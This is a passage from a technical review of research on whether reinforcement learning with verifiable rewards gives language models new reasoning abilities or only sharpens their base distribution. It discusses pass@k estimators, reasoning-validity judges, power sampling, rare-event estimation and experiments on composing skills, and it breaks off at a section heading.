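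Alam and Rastogi think the model trained on lengths learned shortcuts. Their evidence is that simple features of the list predict the trained model's answers well (an R² of 0.74, where 1 is perfect), while the starting model's answers were unpredictable. But the features include quantities from patience sorting, an exact method for this problem, so a model that solved every problem properly would also be very predictable. The poor results on exact subsequences are better evidence of shortcuts.

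### Requiring valid reasoning

Most mathematics problems have no equivalent of the exact schedule, because many different solutions are valid. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, therefore had a model judge the reasoning. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt as a success only if the answer is right and the chain of thought (the written reasoning) is valid. If D of G attempts pass both tests, then

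CoT-Pass@K = 1 − C(G − D, K) / C(G, K),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Suppose 10 of 1,000 attempts reach the right answer, but only one of them by valid reasoning. Pass@100 is then 65% and CoT-Pass@100 is 10%.

The measure excludes solutions like one the base model gave to an AIME problem about rhombuses whose corners lie on a hyperbola. The model wrongly assumed that every such rhombus is a square and also made a mistake about where the diagonals cross, but it still got the correct answer, 480.

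Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with its DAPO-trained version. The base model caught up on ordinary pass@K as the number of attempts grew, and sometimes overtook the tuned model. But the tuned model stayed clearly ahead on CoT-Pass@K for AIME24 and AIME25, up to 1,024 attempts. The difference was much smaller on MATH-500 and AMC23, where the base model soon found valid solutions too. The tuned model showed no improvement on Minerva, which, unlike the training data, has many physics problems and free-form answers.

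They also repeated the DAPO training and found that the share of correct answers with valid reasoning rose from the first steps. Ideal reweighting by a reward for answers can't raise this share on a single problem, because it favours sound and lucky solutions equally. The share probably rose because the model uses the same weights for every problem, so a sound method is rewarded on many problems and a lucky mistake on only a few. After 180 steps the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial fraction of its responses still had flawed reasoning.

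All of this depends on the judge, an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Wen and colleagues ran it three times on each solution and reported results for solutions that passed at least once, at least twice or all three times. If the judge wrongly accepts 10% of flawed solutions and its errors are independent between runs, only 0.1% of flawed solutions will pass all three checks. But if it makes the same errors each time, 10% will still pass.

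A judge biased against the base model's style could explain the tuned model's lead. Random acceptance of flawed solutions can't easily explain it, since that would also benefit the base model's lucky answers. The judge's instructions list missing steps and incomplete justification as errors, and Wu and colleagues measured the base model's AIME24 responses at less than a fifth the length of the tuned model's. The judge might therefore fail a short but sound solution for leaving out steps that the tuned model writes down. The manual checks focused on flawed solutions from the base model, so they could confirm that lucky answers exist but were poorly suited to finding sound solutions that the judge rejected. A fairer check would have people grade a random sample from both models without knowing which model wrote each solution.

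Samineni and colleagues also report better reasoning after RLVR. On problems that only their trained model solved, about 85% of its solutions had no labelled errors, against 0% for the base model. That 0% follows from the definition, because the measure counts only solutions with correct answers and the base model had none on these problems. On problems that both models solved, the trained model still did better, with up to 96% of its solutions free of labelled errors, though these labels came from the same GPT-4o labeller that was right 57.8% of the time.

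## Sampling the base model many times

The most direct way to find out whether a base model can solve a problem is to let it try many times. Most of the dispute has been about pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct, averaged over a set of problems. Measuring pass@k requires only samples and an automatic way to check them, without access to the models' probabilities.

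### Estimating pass@k

Drawing k attempts and recording whether any of them succeeds gives a very noisy result. Yue and colleagues use a standard estimator from research on program writing. For each problem, they draw n attempts, where n is at least k, and count the correct ones, c. The estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is again the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain no success. With one success in four attempts, three of the six possible pairs contain no success, so pass@2 is 0.5. Putting the observed success rate of 1/4 into the formula 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ would give 0.44, and this shortcut is too low on average. The estimator is right on average for any n, but when n equals k it can only be 0 or 1. Yue and colleagues set n to the largest k on each curve, so the right-hand end of a curve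 is simply the share of problems with at least one success.

On a single problem, the model with the higher success rate has the higher pass@k at every k, but curves averaged over several problems can cross. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) plots such averages for sets of just two problems. Suppose a base model solves one problem in 10% of attempts and another in 1%, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0.01%. Average pass@1 rises from 5.5% to 45%, while average pass@256 falls from 96% to 51%. Crossing curves therefore show that training lowered the success rate on some problems, but not where the tuned model's successes on the others came from.

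### Base models against their tuned versions

Yue and colleagues compared base and tuned models on mathematics, programming and questions about images. For mathematics, they used three sizes of Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1-8B, along with versions of these models that other researchers had trained with GRPO. The models made 128 or 1,024 attempts at each problem in six benchmarks, which ranged from grade-school problems to AIME24.

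The tuned models scored higher on a single attempt, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. DAPO-32B and Oat-Zero-7B, two models known for strong AIME24 results, started nearly 30 points ahead of their base models but eventually fell behind. The curves were similar for programming and image questions.

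The lists of solved problems are more informative than the curves. On AIME24, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems. The tuned model solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. On part of the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, the base model solved 23 problems and the tuned model solved 20, including one that the base model missed.

Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level questions. They tested it on 821 other Omni-MATH problems and on MATH500. The table shows results from their GRPO run.

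| Training steps | Omni-MATH pass@1 | Omni-MATH pass@256 | MATH500 pass@1 | MATH500 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

Most of the gain in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps, when pass@256 had barely moved. Pass@256 fell later, and by step 450 the loss was about 43 of the 821 Omni-MATH problems. In a comparison of six training algorithms, all six tuned models had a slightly higher pass@256 than the base model on MATH500, and three did on the Omni-MATH test problems. This fits poorly with the paper's statement that base models overtake tuned models on every benchmark. The decline in pass@256 seems to depend a good deal on how long training lasts.

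### Reading the solutions by hand

A correct answer can come from faulty working, so Yue and colleagues read the successful responses to the hardest problems, those a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. On the grade-school set GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the tuned model for 23 of 25. For AIME24, they first removed problems that the base model occasionally got right when told to answer without working, which left 18. Among the hardest of these, the base model had a valid solution for five of six, after they set aside one unclear case, and the tuned model for four of six.

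These are small numbers, and readers may differ over what counts as valid reasoning. The paper prints two of the base model's AIME24 solutions as examples of correct reasoning. In one, the model has to find how many of a town's 900 residents own all four of the listed items. It adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024, then adds 437 and 468 and gets 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel, so the model still gets the right answer, 73. A strict judge would reject this solution, which may partly explain why Wen and colleagues, whose CoT-Pass@K metric requires valid reasoning, found a lasting lead for the tuned model on AIME.

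### The contrast with distillation

Yue and colleagues ran the same test on DeepSeek's distilled version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had learned from a stronger teacher. The distilled model stayed well above its base model at every k they tried, while the version trained by RLVR did not. This shows that pass@k can detect a gain at large k when training supplies new solutions.

The distilled model differs from the RLVR model in much more than the training method. Wu and colleagues made a closer comparison by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one dataset, once with supervised fine-tuning and once with DAPO. With 256 attempts at each of 1,547 mathematics problems, the supervised model solved 101 problems that the base model had failed and failed 50 that it had solved. The corresponding numbers for DAPO were 48 and 112. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to the training objective. But supervised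 fine-tuning needs written solutions to copy, whereas DAPO uses only the final answers, so the two runs also used very different amounts of information.

### Longer and broader training

ProRL's developers reached the opposite conclusion from Yue and colleagues. They argue, as *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) summarises it, that prolonged reinforcement learning expands what a model can solve and keeps it ahead of its base model. They say base models catch up mainly in fields such as mathematics, where earlier training had already prepared them well, and that RLVR can add much more elsewhere. They trained their model on a wide range of tasks, penalised it for departing from a reference model, and regularly reset that reference.

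The penalty alone is unlikely to explain the result. When Yue and colleagues added a small penalty of this kind to their own training, pass@1 stayed about the same and pass@128 fell sharply.

Other work supports the view that results depend on the domain. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) reports on Guru, a pair of models trained by reinforcement learning in several domains. Even with many attempts at each puzzle, both models solved more Zebra Puzzles than their base models did. The researchers think these logic puzzles are rare in pretraining data. On AIME, the curves of the larger Guru model and its base model never crossed.

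Gains on some problems and losses on others can also cancel out in an average. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) took the problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts and retested them after every pass through the training data. A noticeable fraction became solvable, but overall pass@256 did not rise, because a larger number of previously solved problems went unsolved. With training updates restricted to problems with no successes in eight attempts, pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the base model's. This second result is stronger than the first, because the base model would have solved some of the problems it failed in all 256 attempts if it had been run again.

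### Problems kept, gained and lost

To separate gains from losses, Wu and colleagues sort problems into four groups: those that both models solve (kept), those that only the tuned model solves (gained), those that only the base model solves (lost), and those that neither solves. They then compute two rates:

retention rate = kept / (kept + lost),

discovery rate = gained / (kept + gained).

The retention rate is the share of the base model's solved problems that the tuned model still solves. The discovery rate is the share of the tuned model's solved problems that the base model did not solve.

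For ProRL-1.5B-v1, Wu and colleagues made 8,192 attempts at each mathematics problem and 2,048 at each of the others, which covered science, programming, logic, language and factual questions. Both ProRL and its base model solved 2,400 problems, only ProRL solved 36, only the base model solved 163, and neither solved the remaining 805. That gives a retention rate of 93.6% and a discovery rate of 1.5%. Wu and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes models more precise but rarely extends the range of problems they can solve.

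The discovery rate is low partly because the base model failed so few problems. On MATH500 it solved 498 of the 500, so even a perfect tuned model would have had a discovery rate of only 0.4%. It makes more sense to divide the gains by the number of problems the base model failed, as in the second-last column below. The last column similarly divides the losses by the number of problems the base model solved.

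| Tuned model | Kept | Gained | Lost | Neither | Gained, as share of base failures | Lost, as share of base successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 | 4.3% | 6.4% |
| AceReason-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 | 4.4% | 2.0% |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 | 4.1% | 3.1% |
| AceReason-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 | 1.6% | 0.9% |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 | 3.5% | 0.9% |
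| OLMo-2-1B | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 | 12.2% | 12.0% |

(The 14-billion-parameter models had half as many attempts as ProRL, and OLMo had 256 per problem, on mathematics only.)

Every model lost more problems than it gained. But in every row except ProRL's, problems the base model had failed were at least as likely to change status as those it had solved. The results also vary by subject. On SciBench, a set of science problems, ProRL gained 10 of the 41 problems its base model had failed and lost 35 of the 651 it had solved. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, it gained 3 of 332 and lost 26 of 101. Training on reasoning tasks gives a model no obvious way to learn new facts, so the SimpleQA results are weak evidence about whether RLVR can extend reasoning.

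The totals also exclude Reasoning Gym, the collection of generated puzzles that includes the tasks ProRL's developers had identified as hard for the base model. Wu and colleagues plot the results for those tasks separately. ProRL improved on a few, such as colouring larger graphs, and got worse on others, such as working out family relationships.

### How much chance contributes

A problem can change groups even if training did nothing. Suppose a model solves a problem once in k attempts on average. A run of k attempts then contains at least one success 63% of the time. In two runs of the same model, the first succeeds and the second fails 23% of the time, and the reverse happens another 23% of the time. With 150 problems of this kind, the two runs would show about 35 gains and 35 losses.

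Chance could therefore account for all 36 of ProRL's gains, but not for all 163 of its losses, because chance produces gains and losses in equal numbers. If each of the 199 problems that changed had been equally likely to go either way, there would have been about 100 gains, give or take 7. For Phi4-Reason-Plus, the difference between 16 gains and 23 losses is well within what chance would produce. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) uses paired statistical tests, which compare the two models problem by problem, to decide which crossings are genuine. It treats a genuine crossing as a sign of how training redistributes success across problems, not of an absolute limit set by the base model.

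A simple control is to draw two separate sets of attempts from the base model, each as large as the tuned model's, and count the gains and losses between them. Only changes beyond that number need an explanation. The control matters most for problems that the base model rarely solves. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that most losses should occur on these problems. If the base model succeeds once in 100 attempts, 92% of training groups of eight attempts contain no success, and the model may settle on a wrong approach before it sees a right one. This mechanism is plausible, but rarely solved problems are also the most likely to change status by chance.

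A problem counts as gained whether the tuned model solves it once or every time, so even a real gain may be small. By the earlier rule of about 3/n, 8,192 failures in a row only put the base model's success rate below 0.037%. If the tuned model succeeds in half of 8,192 attempts, its success rate is more than 1,300 times that limit, but a single success is compatible with no improvement. Studies would be much easier to interpret if they published the number of successes for each problem and model.

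### Guesses, formats and temperature

With enough attempts, a model can solve a problem by guessing. According to *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, other researchers have pointed out that this creates an artificial floor in pass@k once k reaches about one divided by the chance of a lucky guess. AIME has 1,000 possible answers, so this happens at about 1,000 attempts, far fewer than the 8,192 used by Wu and colleagues.

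Guessing can favour the base model. Suppose neither model can solve an AIME problem. The base model answers with a random integer from 0 to 999 in 10% of its attempts and the tuned model in 1%, and otherwise each repeats one wrong answer. In 8,192 attempts, the base model has a 56% chance of hitting the right number and the tuned model an 8% chance. The problem will often count as lost in tuning, even though the base model couldn't solve it either. This is a realistic worry, since the tuned models' final answers were less varied in every comparison that Wu and colleagues made. Programming problems are a better test, because a program that passes a full set of unit tests is very unlikely to be a guess. On the larger of the two LiveCodeBench versions, ProRL still lost 21 problems and gained 10.

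A base model's correct answers can be marked wrong because of their format. On Reasoning Gym, Wu and colleagues found that the base model often gave the right answer in a form that the checker rejected. It wrote palindromes with spaces between the letters, fractions in typesetting code, and "561 = 3 × 11 × 17" where the checker accepted only the right-hand side. They changed the prompts and the way they extracted answers, and they say this explains why their results differ from those ProRL reported. So part of the reported gain came from learning the expected format. More lenient checking can also introduce errors. In one task, where the base model listed several values for an item, the revised procedure kept the first, which may sometimes have counted an undecided answer as correct.

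Temperature also matters because a higher setting makes repeated attempts more varied but each one less reliable. Yue and colleagues found that the base model got worse above temperature 1, while the tuned model was fairly stable. When they matched the two models' entropy, the tuned model's pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. Lower entropy therefore explains only part of the gap. The fairest comparison would give each model its own best temperature at each k. Because pass@k is sensitive to such settings, *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* advises treating it as informative but incomplete.

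### When a rise in pass@k also counts as sharpening

Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, tested OLMo-2-1B on GSM8K at 13 points during RLVR. Between the first and the last, pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3% and pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9%. Yue and colleagues had taken a fall in pass@256 as evidence of sharpening. Bangera and Gupta observed a rise and also concluded that RLVR only sharpens, because the model could already solve nearly all the problems. If both a rise and a fall support that conclusion, pass@256 does not settle whether RLVR only sharpens.

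The rise is small. The test with 256 attempts appears to have used 128 problems, in which case the two percentages correspond to 121 and 124 solved problems, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The first measurement also came after 200 training steps, so it doesn't show what the model could do before RLVR. Wu and colleagues compared an OLMo-2-1B model before and after RLVR, with the same number of attempts on harder problems, and found slightly more losses than gains.

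Bangera and Gupta also planted arithmetic errors in the model's working and trained simple classifiers to detect them from its internal activations. The classifiers did about equally well throughout training, with an AUROC between 0.80 and 0.84. A different classifier could tell early from late versions of the model at the final answer (0.93), but hardly at all during the reasoning steps. This suggests that training did not change how the model internally represents one kind of error. But a model could learn a new way to solve problems without changing that representation, and a gain of 3.3 points on grade-school arithmetic would not require such a change.

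### Sharpening a base model without training

If RLVR mostly moves probability towards outputs that are already likely under the base model, a better sampler might have the same effect without training. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tested this by sampling from the power distribution, which gives each complete output y a probability proportional to q(y)^α, where q(y) is its probability under the base model. They used α = 4, so an output that is twice as likely as another under the base model becomes 16 times as likely.

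Lowering the temperature has a different effect because it sharpens each next-token distribution separately, regardless of what follows. Suppose a first token "a" leads to a single output with probability 0.4, and "b" leads to three outputs with probability 0.2 each. With α = 2, the power distribution gives "a" a probability of 57%, since 0.4² is larger than 3 × 0.2². The corresponding temperature, 0.5, gives "b" a probability of 69%, since it squares the total probability of "b", and 0.6² is larger than 0.4².

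Nobody can compute the power distribution directly, since that would require adding up every possible output. Karan and Du approximate it with a Metropolis–Hastings procedure:

1. Generate the next block of 192 tokens at temperature 0.25.
2. Pick a random position in everything written so far and regenerate the text from there to the end of the block.
3. Compare q(y)^α for the new and old versions, and correct for how likely the sampler was to propose each one. Accept the new version if the resulting ratio is at least 1, and otherwise accept it with a probability equal to the ratio.
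4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 ten times, then move on to the next block.

The procedure returns a single response and never checks whether an answer is correct. By the paper's estimate, it generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. The paper compares it with GRPO training on mathematics problems. HumanEval contains programming problems, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions.

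| Base model | Benchmark | Plain sampling | Temperature 0.25 | Power sampling | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| | HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| | GPQA | 27.8% | 35.3% | 38.9% | 39.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH500 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| | HumanEval | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |
| | GPQA | 27.8% | 30.3% | 31.8% | 35.4% |
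| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | MATH500 | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
| | HumanEval | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |
| | GPQA | 27.3% | 29.3% | 36.4% | 35.9% |

For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, lowering the temperature alone recovers two thirds of GRPO's gain, and power sampling recovers 87%. The base model's probabilities are therefore enough to pick out most of the solutions credited to GRPO. The Phi results are less impressive than they look, because GRPO hardly helped that model on mathematics and made it worse at programming.

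Plain-sampling scores also depend on the set-up. Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026), in *Power-SMC*, measured Qwen2.5-7B at 64.0% on HumanEval, while Karan and Du measured it at 32.9%, both at temperature 1. The gap is probably due to differences in the prompt or in how the researchers extracted the code. Because the baseline can nearly double in this way, any claimed gain over it is hard to interpret.

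Two methods can solve the same number of problems in different ways, so matching GRPO's accuracy doesn't establish that power sampling does the same thing. Karan and Du offer some evidence that the two are similar. They plotted the average log-probability per token, under the base model, of each method's responses to MATH500. GRPO's responses clustered tightly at the highest values, while power sampling's were slightly lower and more spread out. Padding probably doesn't explain this, since responses averaged 671 tokens with GRPO, 679 with power sampling and 600 with the base model. But a per-token average would barely change if the methods differed in only a few decisive choices.

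Power sampling also kept more variety than GRPO. Its pass@k on MATH500 was higher than GRPO's for every k greater than 1, and matched the base model's at the largest k. So sampling can be sharpened towards likely outputs without losing problems the base model could solve.

Sharpened output can still lie far outside what the base model normally writes. If the coin that lands heads 90% of the time is sharpened with α = 4, a series of 100 flips comes up all heads 98% of the time, whereas the original coin produces such a series about once in 38,000 trials. Power sampling supports the claim that RLVR only sharpens the base model's distribution, but not the claim that the base model would have written the same output anyway.

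### When sharpening fails

Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning*, derive exactly when more sharpening helps. If P is the chance of a correct response at the current α, then

rate of change of P with α = P × (1 − P) × δ,

where δ is the average log-probability of correct responses under the base model minus that of incorrect ones, with both averages taken over samples from the sharpened distribution. Sharpening helps if correct responses are the likelier ones and hurts if they are not. Suppose the base model has only two possible outputs, a wrong one with probability 0.6 and a correct one with 0.4. With α = 4, the chance of a correct response drops to 16%.

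A reward for correct answers would raise that chance instead. Unlike pass@k, problems of this kind could therefore distinguish sharpening towards outputs that are already likely under the base model from reweighting by reward. If a tuned model reliably solves problems on which power sampling makes its base model worse, sharpening alone does not explain its success.

Xiao and colleagues also tried exponents from 1 to 16 on 20 MATH500 problems. Accuracy peaked only at 16 on one problem, was already perfect at 2 on another, and peaked in between on several. No single exponent suits every problem, so results with a fixed α = 4 probably understate what sharpening can do. Their own method adjusts α for each problem according to whether the likelier responses tend to agree on an answer.

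Other follow-up work has mainly made power sampling faster. Azizi and colleagues develop many candidate responses in parallel, dropping those with low weights and copying those with high ones. With Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500, their method scored 71.5% and took 1.6 times as long as ordinary sampling, compared with 28 times for Karan and Du's procedure. In *Sample Where You Struggle*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) regenerate text mainly around points where the model is uncertain. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, their method scored 75.8% on MATH500 and 42.4% on GPQA, and ran up to 12.6 times faster than the original procedure.

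### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

Power sampling finds outputs to which the base model assigns high probability, but it doesn't measure how often the base model would produce a given result. If the base model succeeds once in a billion attempts, ordinary sampling can't measure that rate.

Wu and Hilton (2024) study a simpler version of the problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They estimate how often a small model's most likely next token is a particular rare token when prompts are drawn at random. One family of methods searches for prompts that produce the token and corrects for how unusual those prompts are. If the search finds none, the estimate is zero. The other family fits a distribution to the model's internal activations and calculates the probability from that. Their main version of this second approach splits each activation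 into two parts, assumes the parts are independent, and recombines parts from different prompts to turn n observations into n² artificial ones.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) found that this assumption tends to make rare events look too common. They replaced it with multilevel splitting, which breaks a rare event into a series of more frequent steps. On models with one to four layers and probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, their method was often more accurate than the older one. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily than overestimates, the older method could score better because it tended to overestimate.

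Splitting would suit the question about base models well if a program could check partial solutions, but for most mathematics problems no program can. In the earlier example of 20 two-way decisions, the base model gets all of them right about once in a million attempts, but it gets the first five right once in 32. With a way to check partial solutions, one could keep the successful attempts, continue each of them several times, and check again after ten, fifteen and twenty decisions. The chance of passing each of the four stages is one in 32, so the chance of passing all of them is one in 1,048,576, and a few thousand partial attempts would give a usable estimate of it.

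Another option is to sample from the tuned model and weight each correct solution by q(y)/π(y). If incorrect solutions count as zero, the expected weight per sample equals the base model's success rate. In practice, the estimate will usually be far too low, because the tuned model rarely produces the other correct solutions that the base model might produce.

In safety testing, the rare event is often a harmful response to some prompt among millions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) estimates how likely each prompt in a test set is to elicit a behaviour, and uses the highest of these probabilities to forecast what will happen with many more prompts. Applied to a base model, such a forecast could reveal behaviour that an ordinary test would miss. It depends on the highest probabilities following the same pattern beyond the test set, and it describes the base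 model only before any further training.

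## New combinations of familiar parts

The measures disagree most about solutions that the base model almost never completes, even though it can carry out each step. Suppose a solution has 50 steps and the base model gets each one right 80% of the time. It completes all 50 about once in 70,000 attempts. Each correct step is the model's first choice and has a surprisal of only 0.22 nats, so ranks, averages and surprisal profiles make the solution look familiar. A tuned model that always succeeds does so about 70,000 times as often, so success rates and likelihood ratios make the solution look new.

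Both results are right, because stepwise measures show what the base model does given the earlier steps, while whole-output measures show how often it produces those steps on its own.

In this example, always taking the most likely option would produce the complete solution, so sharpening is enough. A harder case is a model that can do each step separately but not in sequence. Qu's experiments use two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit and drops any carry. Applying F and then G turns 48213 into 82134 and then 12134. The three small models described earlier did each operation almost perfectly on request but solved none of the test problems, which mixed two to four operations.

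An accumulation of small errors can't explain a success rate of 0.03%. If each operation still worked 99% of the time within a sequence, a series of four would succeed 96% of the time. To get 0.03%, at least one of the four must have a probability of 13% or less in context. Testing the operations one at a time would miss this drop in probability, but a surprisal profile of the correct solution would show where it occurs.

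### Learning f(g(x)) from f and g

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 25 string functions with meaningless names. For example, func_16 removes repeated neighbouring letters and func_15 puts brackets around each letter, so func_15(func_16("hess")) is «h»«e»«s». The model first answered questions with the definitions in the prompt. They then removed the definitions and fine-tuned the model on its correct answers, so that it had to learn what each name meant.

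RLVR then rewarded the model for producing the correct final string, with one group of functions used for training and the others for testing. Training on single functions brought accuracy on single functions to about 90%, but left it near zero for three or more nested functions. Training on nested pairs raised accuracy from 5% to about 30% for three nested functions and from 1% to 15% for four, although the model never trained on more than two.

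Rejection fine-tuning on the same pairs gained less than one percentage point on three nested functions. This method samples attempts, keeps the correct ones and applies supervised fine-tuning to them, so the model learns only from its successes.

According to labels from Gemini 2.5 Pro, more than half of the starting model's responses to three-function problems ignored the nesting, and more than a third misread it. After RLVR on pairs of functions, no responses ignored it, and most of the remaining errors were within a single function. This suggests that the model mainly learned how to link functions. But the prompt states which functions to apply and in what order, so the model didn't have to work that out itself.

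The new habit also carried over to Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A model that had learned the basics of Countdown solved about 17% of three-number puzzles. After RLVR on nested string functions alone, it solved 35%. This is good evidence of transfer but weak evidence that training created a new ability, because the model already solved such puzzles fairly often.

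Yuan and colleagues also found that on problems with five nested functions, the tuned model's lead over the base model grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024. They call this clear evidence of a new skill. But reweighting can also produce a widening gap. If training raises the success rate on a problem from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000, the lead is 0.1 points with one attempt and 63 points with 1,024. The two models' success rates would converge only after hundreds of thousands of attempts.

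Other studies have also found that training on separate skills alone does little to help models combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained with RLVR on pairs of mathematical skills often exceeded 69% accuracy on each skill but rarely solved problems that required both. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models on operations on lists, trees and other data structures. Training on single operations helped little with sequences of them, while training on sequences improved both.

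### A grammar in which a program can check every step

Llama's pretraining text probably contains many examples of one operation following another, so RLVR may have amplified behavior the model already had. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* raises this objection and avoids it by training a small transformer from scratch on generated data.

The data come from a grammar with 20 letters. Each letter expands into one to three longer strings, and no string belongs to two letters, so a contraction from a string back to its letter is unambiguous. The pretraining text consists of random chains of single expansions and contractions. In post-training, the model receives a word and has to contract it to a single letter. With the rules q → nd, s → iq and a → qs, one solution is

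ndiq → qiq → qs → a.

The reward depends only on the format and the final letter, so a false step costs nothing if the answer is right. But because the researchers know every rule, a program can sort the steps into four kinds:

| Kind of step | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Primitive | Applies one contraction | ndiq → qiq |
| Macro | Compresses successive contractions into one step | qiq → a |
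| Parallel | Makes independent contractions at once | ndiq → qs |
| Spurious | Has no justification in the rules | ndiq → e |

Responses could have at most 256 tokens. At level 1, the shortest solution made of primitive steps fits within this limit. At level 2 it is one step too long, and each further level, up to level 5, adds another step. RLVR training used levels 1 to 3.

The pretrained model solved 17.5% of 80 test problems when given 1,024 attempts at each. It solved ten of the 16 problems at level 1, three at level 2, one at level 3 and none at levels 4 and 5. The usual bound for zero successes puts its average success rate at each of the two hardest levels below about 0.02%. After RLVR, the model could solve problems at these levels within 16 attempts.

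The audit is essential here because there are only 20 possible answers, so a model that ended every attempt with a random letter would get 56% of problems right within 16 attempts. But after RLVR, few of the model's steps were spurious. Macros began to increase after about 5,000 training iterations and outnumbered primitive steps by about iteration 12,500. Parallel steps appeared later. By the end, most of the macros had already appeared at earlier checkpoints.

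Rejection fine-tuning improved faster at first and then levelled off. It also produced plenty of shortcuts, but many more of them were spurious. The paper traces the difference to failed attempts. Suppose n of G attempts at a problem succeed, and a certain kind of step appears in k⁺ of the successes and k⁻ of the failures. The sign of

k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n)

then shows whether the RLVR method, GRPO, encourages or discourages that step. If two of four attempts succeed and a spurious step appears in one success and both failures, the result is −½, so GRPO discourages it. Rejection fine-tuning copies the whole successful attempt, including the spurious step.

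The paper shows that with unlimited samples and very small updates, both methods would move the model in the same direction. So the gap between them is evidence that GRPO makes better use of limited samples, not that it can create behaviour that rejection fine-tuning can't.

These results bear on the stepwise measures because a new procedure can arise without any single token ranking low under the model that generates it. During RLVR, the sampler kept only the five most likely tokens at each position, so each macro must have first appeared as a run of tokens that were all in the model's top five. Training had already changed the model by then, so these may not have been the base model's top five.

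RLVR also never reliably led to macros when the random chains in the pretraining data contained few contractions. Adding more contractions without placing as many of them in a row barely helped. A macro leaves out the middle of a run of contractions, so a model trained on many such runs may already be closer to writing one.

### How much of the difficulty comes from the token limit

Levels above 1 use the same rules but are hard by design, because a solution that uses only primitive steps exceeds the length limit. Such a solution has a probability of exactly zero, however well the model knows the method. The zeros at levels 4 and 5 therefore show that the pretrained model almost never shortens its work enough. They don't show that it would fail with a higher limit.

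One control is to give the pretrained model a longer limit. It might still fail often, since it solved only 10 of 16 problems at level 1, where the ordinary method fits within the limit. But if the longer limit let it solve a problem, that would suggest RLVR had taught the model to work more briefly on that problem, not to reach a new answer. Scoring the macros under the pretrained model would also show how rare these shortcuts were before RLVR.

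The token limit probably accounts for more of the difficulty in the paper's second experiment, which used the pretrained model Qwen3-4B. The task was to simplify logic circuits within 128 tokens. Supervised fine-tuning first taught the model to remove one gate at a time, with arbitrary symbols in place of the gates' names. The model then solved 39 of the 40 circuits that this method could simplify within the limit, so it clearly knew the method. It rarely solved longer ones, even with 1,024 attempts. After RLVR, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 circuits at the four harder levels, with 16 attempts each. Solutions counted only if they had no invalid steps.

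The shortcuts worked with new variable names, and one pattern appeared that training had never required. (XOR is true when exactly one of its inputs is true, so Y XOR Y is always false.)

| Shortcut | Required during RLVR | Correct uses on test circuits |
|---|---|---|
| X XOR (Y XOR Y) → X | Yes | 20 of 20 |
| X AND (Y XOR NOT Y) → X | Yes | 22 of 22 |
| X OR (Y XOR Y) → X | No | 7 of 9 |
| (X AND Y) OR X → X | No | 0 of 11 |

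Qwen3-4B has surely seen Boolean algebra in pretraining, so it might have recalled the third shortcut rather than worked it out from the first two. But the model never used the fourth shortcut, which is also a standard textbook law. This makes recall less likely and shows how narrowly the model generalised. Skipping lines of working is common in the text that large models learn from, so the general habit was hardly new to Qwen3-4B.

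### Choosing among strategies already taught

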